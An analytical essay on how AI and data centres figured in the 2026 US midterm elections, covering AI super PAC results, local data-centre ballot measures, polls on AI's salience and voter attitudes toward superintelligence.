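Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Public First's record suggests that party mattered more than candidates' positions on AI. It supported AI safety candidates in both parties, and the Democrats won while nearly all the Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future backed the winner, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, while Public First backed Scott Singer, a Republican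 who lost.

Of the Republicans backed by the AI safety group Public First, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. He won despite a populist ad attacking him for supporting tax giveaways to Meta and Mark Zuckerberg, so people who wanted to restrain AI companies were on both sides of the race.

Gage reports that Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance had a combined record of eleven wins out of eleven, but warns that the effect of their spending is hard to separate from the national swing to Democrats. Both groups attacked Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the eleven wins involve only ten candidates. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. If each of the nine had a 90% chance of losing without the groups' spending, and their races were independent, all nine would lose about 39% of the time. The actual chance would be higher because the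 same national swing affected all nine races.

The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a sitting California Democrat whom Leading the Future supported. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, reports that his opponent was the democratic socialist Angela Gonzales-Torres. A swing from Republicans to Democrats can't explain his defeat, but a race against a challenger to his left would have involved many issues besides AI.

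The clearest contest over AI money was for the South Carolina Senate seat held by the Republican Darline Graham. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that AI's supporters had given Graham $4.5 million, more than three times what they gave any other candidate in the country. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, ran ads against "Data Center Darline", arguing that Graham was Trump's puppet and cared more about promoting a data centre than about the cost of living (Newsweek, *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms*, 2026). Andrews won, but her ads attacked an unpopular president, high prices and a data centre together, so the result does not show how much the data centre mattered.

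In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Husted "the face of data centers" (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*) and went on to beat him. Tomorrow Together also paid for ads against Husted as part of a $2.5 million campaign in Ohio and Kansas (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). A poll in October found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, and more than 200 were already running in the state. Brown probably chose the attack because Ohio voters already agreed with it.

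The industry also gained little from defeating an opponent in its most expensive race. Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million by mid-October, including $8.2 million to oppose Alex Bores, a supporter of AI regulation, in New York's 12th district. Bores lost the primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. If the aim was to elect someone friendlier to the industry, the spending failed, and the result doesn't show whether Bores's message was a good one.

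### Local votes on data centres

The local ballot measures are better evidence about AI than the congressional races, because voters were deciding something close to a single question. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them. Five were full bans and twelve were partial bans. Voters also rejected 13 proposals that would have supported or eased construction. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review certain developments, including data centres.

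Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven. Some were partial bans. Conneaut and Defiance, both in Ohio, prohibited only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts.

A good year for Democrats doesn't explain these results as easily. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said there was little difference between Democrats and Republicans in how places voted on restrictions, speaking in a panel discussion reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). A message about present harm from something being built nearby can apparently win support from voters of both parties.

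The measures show less about national opinion. Such votes happen where somebody has already organised opposition or a developer has caused trouble, so 40 out of 41 is not an estimate of how a randomly chosen town would vote. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that some of the measures were direct responses to projects already under way. This fits the earlier finding that perceived injustice predicts protest better when people face a specific decision.

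The reasons people gave had little to do with what AI might become. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard focus group participants call data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Some also seemed to wonder whether the buildings would expand surveillance, a concern closer to a power frame. When he told them that data centres support GPS navigation and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked well enough.

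These votes could still slow the development of advanced AI, whatever the voters had in mind. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning to investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data centre capacity. The bank was responding to the election as a whole, including the new Democratic governors of Georgia and Texas. If enough places refuse data centres, a campaign about noise and electricity bills could restrict computing power more than a petition about extinction would. But a company could also build elsewhere, and then the town would get what it wanted while AI development continued.

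People took other kinds of action before the election. Javaid's story for NPR includes a photograph from a nationwide protest against data centres on July 18, but gives no attendance figure. Hashim and Irwin report that a backlash among OpenAI staff led Brockman to withdraw a $25 million donation to Leading the Future. The staff had influence over their company's president that voters lack, so the case is a poor guide to what would work on the public.

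Even exact counts of marchers, signatures or messages to legislators would not show which frame works best. A petition against superintelligence counts the people who accepted one wording, but not those who saw it and ignored it. Nobody knows how many signers would have preferred a petition about jobs.

### What voters said had moved them

Polls about the election gave figures for AI's importance that ranged from under 1% to 56%. The difference comes mainly from how pollsters asked.

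| Poll | What it asked | Result for AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue in deciding their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1%, last of the options |
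| NBC News exit poll | How much of a factor AI and data centres were | 56% crucial or major |

The low figures measure how prominent AI was in voters' minds, while the exit poll question didn't require voters to rank AI against other issues. Neither type of question shows how many people would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue.

An upper limit is easier to work out. Suppose AI alone decided the votes of 1% of the electorate. Even if they all switched from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin would change by only two points, which would matter in few races. Many of those voters were probably Democrats already, so the real change would be smaller.

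AI could also have influenced voters who named a different issue to pollsters. Reason points out that voters' main worry about data centres was electricity prices, and living costs were the top concern in the NBC poll. Someone angry about a power bill might blame a data centre and still tell a pollster that the issue was prices. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, similarly think AI touched on issues that decided votes, including corruption and a sense that the government serves the wealthy. If so, present-harm and power frames helped by linking AI to grievances voters already had, and a pollster would find it very hard to separate the effect of AI from the effect of those grievances.

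Hashim, who edits the AI policy publication Transformer, concluded the day after the election that AI did not seem to have decided votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. He also judged that industry groups had done badly while safety groups "won big". Both can be true, because the candidates a group backs can win for other reasons.

Others thought AI mattered more. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, saw a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd district as a sign that data centres had played a part. This is plausible, but Democrats also won surprise victories in places with no dispute over data centres, so one district can't show whether the issue made the difference.

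The Cygnal poll also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, and voters placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. A politician could reasonably conclude that regulating AI would be popular, even though few people had chosen a candidate to get it.

### Superintelligence in a poll and on the doorstep

Voters viewed superintelligence itself negatively, but the election barely tested those views. In late September, Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters and defined superintelligent AI as AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos reports that 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it if companies built it.

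The margin of error is about three points, so a majority clearly opposed it. But some of the opposition may have been a reaction to recent news. Earlier that month, Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence (Tharp, 2026, *Washington wakes to the politics of doom*). The suggestion that such fears could sway the midterms goes beyond what the survey found.

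One canvasser who raised AI risk with voters in person was surprised by how open they were. A year earlier, the canvasser would have expected people to answer that AI merely predicts words or is a financial bubble. The canvasser told voters that companies could lose control of AI, and that its developers did not understand how it worked and were moving too fast in an arms race. The conversation could then turn to a candidate who wanted to hold companies responsible for mass harm. The canvasser did not ask anyone to agree that extinction was likely, and thought that talk of everyone dying soon would only discourage people.

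Critics of this account argued that most hostility to AI concerns its use by companies, governments and employers, which ordinary people can't control. They said voters who agree that "we could lose control" probably mean this rather than machines taking over, and may be thinking, for example, of a boss who uses AI to monitor staff.

Some evidence from the campaign supports the critics. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic candidates in Texas and Michigan, said voters felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", rather than being angry about one particular thing AI was doing. The critics also have support from Quinnipiac, which found that more people worried about humans using AI to do harm than about autonomous agents.

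But Bryson Gillette asked specifically whether humans would keep control of a system smarter than they are, and most people doubted it. Another person who discussed AI with the public reported that people mainly asked whether it would take their jobs and whether it would take over the world as in *Terminator*, though they took the jobs question more seriously. At least some voters therefore think of machines when they hear about losing control. A canvasser could find out how many by asking people, before explaining anything, to say in their own words what they think would happen.

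The misunderstanding may not matter if both sides want the same law. The canvasser argued that political allies don't have to agree on why AI is dangerous, and liability for mass harm would apply whether the harm came from a company's recklessness or from a system that escaped its control. Campaigners would strain the alliance if they demanded a complete halt to AI development. The canvasser expected a halt would now cause a recession, which would set people worried about their jobs against people worried about extinction.

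### Why the results don't rank the frames

Campaigns chose their messages to suit their candidates, opponents and districts, so differences in the results can't be attributed to the messages. Two comparisons made after the election show how misleading that attribution can be.

Newsweek had scored every member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost were "boosters", meaning they favoured faster AI development. This doesn't show that voters punished support for AI, because the magazine didn't check whether boosters were less common among Republicans who kept their seats.

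Reason, however, reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It argues that the issue no longer set Democrats apart because both parties had turned against data centres. A simpler explanation may be that these ads ran more often in close races, where candidates win by less than in safe ones regardless of what their ads are about. By Tech Oversight's count, campaigns used messages about technology companies in 86% of toss-up Senate races and in all the toss-up races for governor.

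Timing adds to the problem, because the ads reached voters during the same weeks as warnings from inside the AI companies, several incidents involving AI agents and Trump's new name for the technology. In Montana, the dangers of unregulated AI had become a focus of the campaign by mid-September, according to *AI enters the chat; Poll results reveal surprises* (Mauk, Saldin and Larson, 2026). People who saw the extinction ad there had therefore probably heard plenty about AI already.

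A campaign could run a fairer test by choosing at random which precincts, the small areas in which officials count votes, receive leaflets with a power frame and which receive a capability frame. Suppose analysts can use past elections to predict each precinct's result with a typical error of three points. By the same reasoning as for surveys, the number of precincts needed for each frame is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² ÷ d²

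where d is the difference in vote share, in points, that the campaign wants to detect. A half-point difference requires about 560 precincts per frame, which a statewide campaign could manage. A difference of a tenth of a point requires about 14,000, and given how little campaign ads usually change votes in the field, the smaller difference is the more likely one.
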